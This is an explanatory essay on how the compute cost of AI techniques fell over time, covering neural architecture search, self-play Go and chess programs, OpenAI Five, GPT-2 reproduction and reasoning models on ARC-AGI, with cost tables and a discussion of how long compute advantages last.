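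*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The method kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each round, it drew 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate one with a small random change, trained the copy and removed the oldest network. A search took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. In five runs of each method, evolution found good designs sooner than a controller did, but both reached similar accuracy by the end, so evolution helped mainly when a search had to stop early. Another method, which started with simple cells and worked up to complex ones, needed about 225 GPU-days.

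The largest saving came when Pham and colleagues stopped training candidates separately. Their method, ENAS, treats every possible design as a path through one large network. Each operation in that network has one set of weights, which all designs that include the operation use and update. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights for one pass through the training images and training the controller for about 2,000 steps. The controller learns from the accuracy that sampled designs achieve with the current shared weights.

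Judging a design this way requires only a small batch of images, whereas Zoph and Le needed a full training run for each one. Only the final design has to be trained from scratch. The search took under 16 hours on one GPU, and the resulting network mislabelled 2.89 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller. A controller has to learn by trial and error because a design either includes an operation or does not, so nobody can calculate whether slightly more of it would help. DARTS makes the choice gradual. At each connection in the cell, it runs all the candidate operations and takes a weighted average of their results:

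output = Σ pₒ × o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′).

Here x is the input, o(x) is the result of operation o, and αₒ is an adjustable score. Gradient descent, which trains a network's weights, can also adjust these scores. If three operations start with equal shares and finish with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, DARTS keeps the first and drops the other two.

In principle, judging any change to the scores requires fully retraining the weights. Liu and colleagues approximated this with a single training step. They also fitted the weights and the scores to separate sets of images. When they fitted both to the same images, the error rose from 2.76 percent to at least 3.56 percent, worse than the best of 24 random designs (3.29 percent).

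One run of DARTS took a day on one GPU, and Liu and colleagues ran it four times because the results depend partly on the random starting weights. Choosing among the four designs took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5 GPU-days. A year later, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reported a search that took 0.17 GPU-days on a newer chip.

| Search | Cost in GPU-days | GPU | CIFAR-10 error | Trained with cutout |
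|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | K40 | 3.65% | No |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | P100 | 2.65% | Yes |
| Real and colleagues (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | K40 | 2.55% | Yes |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | 0.5 | GTX 1080 Ti | 2.89% | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (DARTS) | 4 | GTX 1080 Ti | 2.76% | Yes |

Cutout, a training trick that blanks out part of each image, lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41 to 2.65 percent without any change to the design, so the first row is not comparable with the others. Training differences also affect the other rows. When Liu and colleagues retrained two of the designs from compute-intensive searches with their own code, NASNet-A had an error of 2.83 percent and AmoebaNet-A 3.12 percent. With the same training code, the four-day search on CIFAR-10 did as well as searches that had taken thousands of GPU-days.

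### How much cheaper chips could explain

Zoph and Le used the same model of GPU as Real and colleagues, so faster chips don't explain the sevenfold fall from 22,400 to 3,150 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues cut GPU-days by a factor of 11, but they used faster GPUs. They estimate that their search was about seven times more efficient after accounting for the faster hardware.

The GPU-hours needed for a search fell from 537,600 in Zoph and Le's paper to under 16 in Pham and colleagues' paper 15 months later, a factor of at least 33,600. At 49 percent a year, hardware price-performance would have improved by a factor of 1.6 in that time, and would have taken about 26 years to produce the whole reduction. The K40 was already an old chip in 2016, so the actual difference in speed between the two papers' GPUs was larger than 1.6. But even if the newer GPU was five times as fast, better algorithms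 would still account for a factor of about 6,700.

### Whether the cheap searches were as good

Fully training a network is a fairly direct way to measure how good its design is. Testing the design with shared weights gives only an estimate, because those weights must also suit many other designs. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that this keeps any single design from reaching its best performance.

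The estimates can be poor. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared rankings from shared weights with rankings from separate training. The two were correlated, but the shared-weight rankings varied a lot between runs, and the designs they put first ranked only about 15th to 19th when trained separately. *SGAS* (2019) also found that a design's performance during a search was usually a weak predictor of its performance after full training.

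Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether these search methods were much better than random choice. Their baseline picked designs at random, trained each for a short time, and continued only with the most promising. With about as much compute as DARTS, it found a network with an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.89 for ENAS and 2.76 for DARTS. The baseline and ENAS are effectively tied, since they differ by only four photographs in 10,000. Li and Talwalkar also combined random choice with shared weights, and got the best result that any architecture search had achieved on the Penn Treebank text collection.

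Random search does well partly because people choose the options it samples from. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller beat random search by over one percentage point after short training runs, a smaller lead than in Zoph and Le's original search. They concluded that their set of possible cells was so well constructed that even random cells were fairly good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) proposes comparing each method with random designs from the same options, trained in the same way, to separate the effect of the search from the effects of the options and the training recipe.

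Searching still has some value. Real and colleagues also found that evolution and the controller both beat random search under identical conditions, and the survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) concludes that random search is less efficient. But people design the set of options to search, and that set probably accounts for a large part of the results. This fits well with Rodney Brooks's argument that human ingenuity moves to another part of the system.

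The results were also hard to reproduce. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. All lacked the random seeds, and some also lacked the search code. ENAS had reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues got 58.6 when they trained the published design, and 63.1 when they reran the search with the public code. Pham and colleagues later released new code and reported that it reproduced their result, but Li and Talwalkar did not check this.

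However, the expensive searches may have had the same problems. Their developers had not released the search code, and few outsiders could have afforded to run it. Researchers could check the later methods because those cost little to run.

The methods that use less compute also don't work equally well on every problem. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024) tested several on eight new datasets. One descendant of DARTS came first on four of them. Another came first on two but was 10 percent less accurate than the other methods on a third dataset. One remedy is to use shared weights only for screening. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) ranks the promising candidates again, independently, before training the final network, which restores a little of the original method's computation at the stage where it helps most.

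### What the expensive searches left behind

A search takes a lot of computation once, but anyone can use the design it finds. Within a limit of about 570 million multiply-and-add steps per image, suitable for phones, NASNet-A labelled 74.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for MobileNet and 70.9 percent for ShuffleNet, two mobile networks designed by hand. That lead had nearly disappeared by 2018, when DARTS, by Liu and colleagues, listed a version of ShuffleNet at 73.7 percent.

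EfficientNet, a family of models that also began with an architecture search, stayed in use longer. Its smallest model set the 44-fold efficiency record against AlexNet. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that programmers had copied the public code for EfficientNet and a related object detector more than 4,000 times.

Google researchers also applied the method to language. A search in December 2018 found the Evolved Transformer, which translated slightly more accurately than the standard large Transformer, with 1.6 times fewer operations and 1.1 to 1.3 times less training time. A search in 2021 found Primer, which matched the original Transformer's quality and was 4.2 times faster, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Neither became the standard design for language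 models.

### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer

The search for the Evolved Transformer became a well-known example of wasteful AI research. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that running the search on ordinary GPUs would have emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Renting the GPUs would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million. The Evolved Transformer improved the best translation score by just 0.1 points on BLEU, a scale that compares machine translations with human ones.

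Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had run the search, calculated that it had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. The search had trained about 15,000 candidates for a total of 979 million steps. Each step used a smaller Transformer than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which took 2.3 times less computation, and batches of text an eighth of the size. Those two differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

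The correction is convincing on emissions, but it doesn't change one of the original figures. Strubell and colleagues also estimated the cost of running the search on TPUs, the Google chips it actually used. They took 32,623 hours of chip time from the search paper, and Patterson and colleagues count 32,633, so the two groups agree on how much computing Google did. The estimate of $44,000 to $147,000 at public cloud rates therefore still holds. That is less than a twentieth of the estimate for ordinary GPUs, but in 2019 it was far more than most researchers could spend on one experiment.

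The two groups disagree more about which benefit to weigh the search against. Strubell and colleagues weighed it against a 0.1-point gain on one task. Patterson and colleagues argue that a developer searches once for each type of problem and then uses the design many times. Google used the Evolved Transformer for its chatbot Meena, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in a single training run, 15 times what the search had emitted.

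The estimate of 48.5 tonnes is probably too high. It implies that the Evolved Transformer cut Meena's energy use by a third, but in translation it saved only 25 percent. A 25 percent saving would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

Whether such a search saves more compute than it uses depends mostly on the size of the training runs that use its result. The search that found the Evolved Transformer took 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The design saved about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each time someone trained a large translation model, so it would have taken about 500 such runs to recover the compute spent on the search. Training Meena took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so a 3 percent saving on that one run would have been enough. As training runs grow, a search that uses a fixed amount of compute becomes easier to justify, provided that a design chosen in small experiments still helps in large ones. That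 may not hold, because the benefit of some techniques depends on scale.

### Starting from a trained language model

Searching for a whole new architecture is much harder with modern language models, because training even one good candidate is so expensive. Some recent searches avoid this expense by changing parts of an already trained model.

For each layer of a trained model, Nvidia's Puzzle method, from 2024, trains substitutes that imitate the layer but take less compute to run. It then estimates how much each substitute lowers the model's quality and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the best combination within given limits on speed and memory. Finally, it trains the assembled model to imitate the original as a whole. Nvidia applied Puzzle to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The resulting model had 51 billion parameters, produced text 2.17 times as fast on one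 GPU and kept 98.4 percent of the original's benchmark accuracy. The retraining used 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for training the original.

Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, from 2025, changes only the attention layers. Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so it takes a lot of compute on long texts. Linear attention takes less because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, but it loses some detail. The search freezes the rest of the network and tests which layers need full attention and which linear design suits the others. Nvidia reports that its 2-billion-parameter model matches or beats other small models in accuracy and generates text up to 53.6 times as fast. The largest speedups come on very long texts.

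Others have further reduced the compute this kind of search needs. *DASH* (2026) uses gradients, as DARTS did, to choose between types of attention, and takes minutes on a single GPU.

These gains mostly make models cheaper to run, so they are not comparable with compute-equivalent gains in training. The low search costs also exclude the largest expense, which is training the original model. These methods reuse weights from a full-scale training run, much as weight sharing saved compute by reusing weights across candidates. A group that can't afford such a run can still use these methods if a developer publishes its model's weights.

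### Language models as the controller

In 2026, several researchers used a language model as the controller. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits a small language model's training code, runs the code, and measures how well the trained model predicts new text. The agent receives this measurement as its reward and uses a record of earlier experiments to choose the next edit. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) belong to the same line of work.

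The loop is close to Zoph and Le's, but an agent that writes code can change nearly anything, including the optimizer and the learning rate, while their controller could choose only from fixed options, such as four filter heights. Their controller also began with random weights, so everything it learned about good designs came from its 12,800 trials. A language model has already learned from a large amount of published research and may need far fewer trials.

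*AutoResearch-RL* reports that its agent outperformed human experts and simpler language-model agents on a benchmark based on nanochat, a small open project that reproduces GPT-2's performance. The agent runs its experiments on a single GPU and was still finding improvements after a week. Much like Li and Talwalkar's random baseline, it stops weak experiments early, which yields up to 2.4 times as much progress from the same number of trials.

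*AutoResearch-RL* also proves that its search eventually finds the best result within its reach. This is a weak guarantee, because random search would also find it given enough time. The comparison with human experts is better evidence that the agent is useful, though only for very small models. An improvement found on one GPU may shrink or disappear in a large training run, and checking whether it holds up still takes a large budget.

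Each trial again trains a network from scratch, as in the 2016 search, where this made the method so expensive. This is now affordable because GPUs are much faster and the target models are small. But the controller is far more expensive to create. Zoph and Le trained theirs during the search, while a capable language model requires a frontier training run, whose cost the developer recovers from millions of other uses.

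### How long the advantage lasted

The advantage of being among the few who could afford automated search lasted about 15 months, from Zoph and Le's paper in November 2016 to ENAS in February 2018. Without better algorithms, it would have lasted much longer. Ten years of hardware improvement, at 49 percent more compute per dollar each year, would by now have cut the price of the original search 54-fold, to what 415 GPU-days cost in 2016. A well-funded university group could pay that, but it is still hundreds of times the price of an ENAS search.

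A method that used less compute took about as long to match the results, at least on CIFAR-10, where DARTS matched NASNet-A 11 months after NASNet-A appeared. The compute-intensive approach stayed in use longer on harder problems. Google ran its search for the Evolved Transformer ten months after ENAS and still trained the candidates separately, though it stopped more than 13,000 of the 15,000 early. Its researchers evidently did not regard shared weights as a full substitute, and the evidence on unstable rankings suggests they had good reason.

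In the third sense, continued use by leading developers, the general technique has lasted longer than the original procedure. Zoph and Le moved on to searching for cells within eight months, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes searches that take thousands of GPU-days as impractical. Nvidia and others still use automated search ten years later, mostly to make existing designs cheaper to run. The basic architecture of language models is still one designed by hand.

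## Other expensive methods: games, language models and long reasoning

Zoph and Le's architecture search method was obsolete within two years, but automated search survived and became affordable. Three other expensive achievements can be compared in a similar way: programs that learn games by playing against themselves, the language model GPT-2, and models that reason at great length. Few could afford them at first, and each now has a cheaper successor. They differ in how far the price fell, why it fell, and whether anyone still uses the method.

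### Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained for several months and used 48 TPUs to play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training and needed four TPUs to play.

In this kind of self-play, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually produces better move probabilities than the network alone. The program plays a whole game this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, and the next games use the stronger network.

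Playing the games takes most of the compute, because every move requires hundreds of network evaluations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs to play games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. Reducing the total compute therefore meant learning more from each game or using less compute to play it.

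Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero, about a year later. AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less compute, and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8.

The cause of this saving is unclear. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted the new one only if it won clearly, while AlphaZero skipped this test and continually updated a single network. AlphaZero also stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every position to learn from. That made the method more general but should, if anything, have slowed its learning of Go.

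The two programs may also not have been equally strong. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and they note that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for far longer. Hernandez and Brown do not say which version their compute figure describes. If it describes the longer run, much of the eightfold saving comes from the difference in training length.

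KataGo is a much better comparison. Facebook had replicated AlphaZero's method for Go in ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo on about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo then won about 60 percent of its games against ELF's final network. Both programs trained on the same type of GPU, so none of the 50-fold reduction in GPU time came from faster chips. Hardware improving at 49 percent a year would have taken nearly ten years to produce the same reduction.

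To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one group of changes at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer each version took to reach the same strength.

| Change | How it helps | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Search deeply on only a quarter of the moves | Plays more games for the same compute | 1.37× |
| Force some search of unlikely moves, then remove the useless ones from the training data | Finds surprising good moves without teaching bad ones | 1.25× |
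| Pool information from the whole board | Lets distant stones affect the judgement of a local position | 1.60× |
| Predict the opponent's reply as well | Gives more feedback per position | 1.30× |
| Predict the final score and who will own each point | Shows which part of the board the network misjudged | 1.65× |
| Supply Go-specific features, such as capturing patterns | Spares the network from having to discover them | 1.55× |

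The first change resolves a conflict between the network's two tasks, predicting winners and choosing moves. Each game has only one result, so learning to predict winners takes many games, which favours quick, shallow searches. But learning to choose moves takes deep searches, because a shallow search seldom improves on the network's first guess. KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of the moves, learned only from those positions, and played the other moves quickly.

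The six savings multiply to 9.1×. The first four changes, which could apply to other games, contribute 3.6×, and the two that are specific to Go contribute 2.6×. Human knowledge of Go therefore still helped, although AlphaZero had worked without it.

That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that some techniques became more useful as training went on, and that better engineering also helped. Two choices not shown in the table probably mattered too. KataGo began with a network that took about 1/24 as much compute to evaluate as its final one, and enlarged it in three steps. It also averaged about 400 search steps per move for most of the run, while ELF used 1,600.

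Three of the general changes helped little early in training and more later, so a very short test would have undervalued them. This is a small example of the problem with testing techniques whose gain grows with compute.

KataGo's developers later used most of the compute they had saved relative to ELF to make their program stronger. By 2022 they had trained its latest networks for more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is 29 times as much as the first run and more than half of what ELF had used.

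Training a very strong chess program through self-play no longer requires thousands of chips. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network from scratch on eight GPUs in two and a half days. Using 100,000 search steps per move, it slightly outscored the chess program Stockfish 13, which was limited to examining 200,000 positions. The Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 was an older, weaker version, but it examined about 70 million positions a second and had a minute per move, so these matches don't show how close Braun's program comes to AlphaZero.

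### OpenAI Five and its rerun

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. It then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map, and each team sees only part of it. A game lasts about 20,000 of the program's time steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

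Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit the result to scaling up existing techniques. Training took ten months and used up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network. The updates took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day). This total excludes the compute for playing the games.

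Throughout those months the developers kept changing the network and the training rewards, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Training a new network after each change would have cost too much. Instead the developers used a method they called surgery, which transferred a trained network's skill to a network with a different shape or different inputs. In the simplest case, they added new parts so that the enlarged network at first behaved exactly like the old one. They performed surgery more than 20 times.

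OpenAI later trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Hernandez and Brown report that it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, two months after the championship match. They convert this to a doubling time of 25 days, but warn that it reflects one group's work over a short period and is not comparable with their rates for image recognition.

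The fivefold gap is mostly the difference between discovering how to do something and doing it again, so it would be misleading to call it algorithmic progress in the usual sense. Rerun needed no new learning algorithm. It started with settings that had taken ten months to find, and the game's rules stayed the same while it trained. Hernandez and Brown say that the changing game accounts for some of the compute used originally, but that it is hard to tell how much. Any group that copies a finished system gets some of this saving.

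Surgery itself may have saved more. If OpenAI had restarted training after each of the 20 changes and reached the final level every time, it would have needed about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times what it used, even if each run had taken as little compute as Rerun. That is an upper limit, since nobody would have trained every early version to the final level.

OpenAI retired the system in April 2019, although no cheaper method had replaced it. It had served its purpose, and OpenAI would have had to pay for more training every time the game changed. The system could also play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and the trained network was useless for anything else. Even a method that uses compute well can lose its value because nobody needs another result of that kind.

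### What it costs to train another GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, the creator of nanochat, calculates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold, from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, or about 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per TPU. In January 2026 nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a combination of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

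If hardware contributed a factor of 6 (Byrnes's guess) to 16 (at Epoch AI's rate), algorithms, engineering and better data together must have contributed the remaining factor of 100 to 40. At Epoch AI's hardware rate, they improved by about 1.7× a year, close to the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.6×, though the speedrun's figure excludes better data.

Nanochat's history gives a cleaner measurement because the hardware stayed the same. When the project began in October 2025, slightly outperforming GPT-2 took about 12 hours of training on eight H100s, according to Willison's *nanochat*. At $24 an hour, that cost about $290. By March 2026 the record was 2.02 hours, and Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40. Changes to software and data made training about seven times faster.

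This pace is unlikely to be typical. The first version of nanochat was meant to be short and easy to read, so it left obvious savings. Many of the improvements had already appeared in the code for the NanoGPT speedrun, so at least some of the gains from that contest carried over to a larger model.

Data again made a large difference. In early 2026 a switch to less precise arithmetic and a slightly larger model cut the record time by about 4 percent, and larger batches of text cut it by another 5 percent. Then a new dataset cut it by 27 percent, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Nanochat's contributors also choose changes by their effect on the score they want to beat, while OpenAI developed GPT-2 before anyone had assembled this combination of tests. A model that matches GPT-2 on the combined score may therefore be worse at something the tests do not cover.

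Hardly anyone would now train a model of GPT-2's quality in order to use it, though GPT-2 has become a convenient test bed for new ideas. The method behind it, pre-training a Transformer on as much text as the budget allows, is still in use on a much larger scale. The price of matching GPT-2 fell by 2.5× a year, while Epoch AI's latest figures show developers' spending on their largest runs rising by about 3.5× a year. Hobbyists can now afford to reproduce the $43,000 result, but frontier pre-training is further out of their reach than it was in 2019.

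### Paying for longer reasoning

Extra compute after training can also make self-play programs stronger. Braun's chess network has a rating of about 1,660 when it plays its first choice without searching, about 2,930 with 1,000 search steps per move, and about 3,250 with 100,000. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about three quarters of the available points in a match. About 80% of the network's gain comes from the first 1,000 steps.

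Language models can spend more compute on an answer in two ways. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it checks its steps and gives up on approaches that fail. Or it can attempt the same question many times, and a vote or a second model then picks one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

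1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem one time in 50, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 11 percent with six attempts and almost 100 percent with 1,024. But the right answer still has to be selected, and a vote selects it only if it is more common than any single wrong answer. If a wrong answer is more common, extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

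In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated how far this could go. The ARC Prize organisation tested a preview of the reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports these results on 100 unpublished puzzles:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
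|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

An attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer ones, and raised the score by 12 points. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5. The o3 costs are partly hypothetical because OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize first used other prices and now calculates the costs from the price of o3-pro, a later product.

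In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 on its lowest setting reaches a similar score on ARC-AGI-1, 88.0 percent, for $0.67 per puzzle. The cost per puzzle is about 6,800 times lower than with o3's 1,024 attempts, a drop that took under two years. AI chips improved by a factor of about two at most in that time, so hardware explains very little of the drop.

The 6,800-fold fall in cost is correct but overstates the progress, because it is measured from o3 with 1,024 attempts. At that point, extra attempts raised the score very little, so a modestly better model could replace an enormous number of them. Measured from the six-attempt setting, the cost fell only about 40-fold, though the score also rose by 12 points. Both comparisons use prices, which include the seller's margin and don't directly measure how many operations a model performed.

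The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also reports that AI companies now tune their systems to the benchmark's particular logic. OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training set. Part of the fall in price is therefore specific to ARC-AGI-1. Prices also fell quickly at lower scores. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's small o4-mini model scored 21 percent for about five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 for a comparable result.

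Developers still use long reasoning, but on harder problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so that test leaves little room for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in game-like environments whose rules they have to discover. R&D World reports that two runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 and $18,817. Both runs cost less than the $456,000 spent on o3's 100 puzzles, but they were still expensive for a single test.

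A developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has a useful model, while a customer can buy extra reasoning one question at a time. Many people could have afforded $4,560 for one important answer in 2024, though only a few could have paid that for every question.

### How much training compute reasoning replaces

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match one trained to reason. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably based on. For o1 and GPT-4o, the ratio was about 9× on a test of graduate-level science.

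Across several pairs of models and three tests of mathematics and science, the compute-equivalent gain was between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training compute. A comparison of Claude models with and without extended thinking suggests that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking increased that another 10 to 20 times. A developer who relies on longer answers saves money on training but pays more for every question, so this approach makes most sense for hard questions that are worth a high price.

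Ho and Berg describe several weaknesses in their method. They had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. As in Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, improving algorithms distort the curve and probably make the gain look too small. The gain also depends heavily on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Tasks with easily checked answers are easier to train for, and benchmarks tend to contain such tasks.

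### An expensive approach that developers dropped

If a little extra training on reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, then training a very large model without it is an inefficient use of compute. OpenAI released such a model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Ho and Berg note that o1 and even the small o3-mini beat it on a test of open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and had probably used more training compute.

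OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which used less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Large-scale pre-training lost its appeal because the same money achieved more elsewhere, not because anyone had found a cheap way to pre-train a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI finds the same contrast across the industry. Since September 2024, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

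OpenAI dropped its plan of improving models mainly by making them larger, though perhaps only for a time. A larger model can also learn to reason, and once a developer has made the easy gains from post-training, more pre-training may again be the better investment. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### The cases compared

| Case | First cost | Later cost of a similar result | Fall | Main reasons | What became of the method |
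|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | 22,400 GPU-days | Under 1 GPU-day | over 30,000× | Shared weights; some from faster GPUs | Survives in cheaper forms |
| Self-play in Go (ELF to KataGo) | 74 GPU-years | 1.4 GPU-years | 50× | Algorithms and engineering; none from hardware | Still used, with larger runs |
| OpenAI Five | 770 petaflop/s-days | About 150 petaflop/s-days | 5× | Known settings and a fixed game | Retired |
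| GPT-2 | $43,000 | $73, later about $40 | 600× to 1,100× | Software and data; 6× to 16× from hardware | Model obsolete, pre-training much larger |
| o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 | $4,560 per puzzle | $0.67 per puzzle | 6,800×, or 40× from the cheaper setting | Better models and tuning; about 2× from hardware | Still used, on harder tasks |
| Very large model without reasoning training (GPT-4.5) | Not published | None known | None known | Not applicable | Dropped, perhaps temporarily |

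The percentages and ratios can't be compared across rows, since some compare operations or chip time and others compare prices. Two patterns still seem fairly robust. Wherever a result came to need much less compute, chip time or money, improvements other than hardware accounted for most of the reduction. And the methods that survived were those that could use more compute to produce something people still wanted, such as a stronger Go program, a better language model or answers to harder questions. OpenAI Five could probably have kept improving too, but there was little demand for a better Dota player.

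Being able to reproduce an old result cheaply also did little to make frontier work affordable. Go is a partial exception. One developer with 27 GPUs could surpass the program that Facebook had trained on 2,000, because the largest companies had stopped competing in Go, whereas they kept raising their budgets for language models.

The choice of cases makes these patterns look stronger than they are. A fall in cost is easy to find when someone has reproduced a famous result and advertised the saving. If an expensive method fails, its developers have little reason to publish what they spent. Berner and colleagues mention in a footnote that they considered Q-learning and evolutionary methods for Dota before choosing the algorithm that first showed progress, and they report many unsuccessful attempts at surgery, but they don't give the cost of either. Unusually, Braun documents changes that improved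 one part of the system without making the system play better, but that project was cheap to begin with.

Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and that people agreed had seen large progress. They acknowledge that heavily funded problems may be the ones where progress is already happening. A fair sample would follow every method that needed a lot of compute in a given year, including those that later disappeared. No such list exists, so nobody knows what share of compute-intensive methods ever come to need little compute.

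The table also leaves out techniques that needed little compute from the start. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that the experiment that introduced the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than an eight-thousandth of what OpenAI Five later used. Anyone with a few GPUs could have run it. The most expensive training runs in the world are now based on the Transformer.

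## How long an advantage bought with compute lasts

Most of the expensive results described so far became much cheaper within a few years, which suggests a general argument that high-compute techniques soon lose their value. As hardware gets cheaper, more people can experiment with a technique, and some of them find a way to get the same result with less compute. Nobody then needs the original technique, so whoever paid for it early had only a short advantage.

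Architecture search did become cheap this quickly, but each step of the argument can fail.

### The overtaking argument, step by step

Cheaper hardware widens access, but slowly. At the recent rate, a hundredfold fall in the price of computation takes eleven and a half years.

Greater compute efficiency also lets more people experiment. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the range of uses to grow once individuals and academic groups can take part, because their interests are broader than those of companies. But people with small budgets are less likely to discover techniques whose advantage grows with compute, because these techniques look like failures until they have enough compute to outperform the alternatives.

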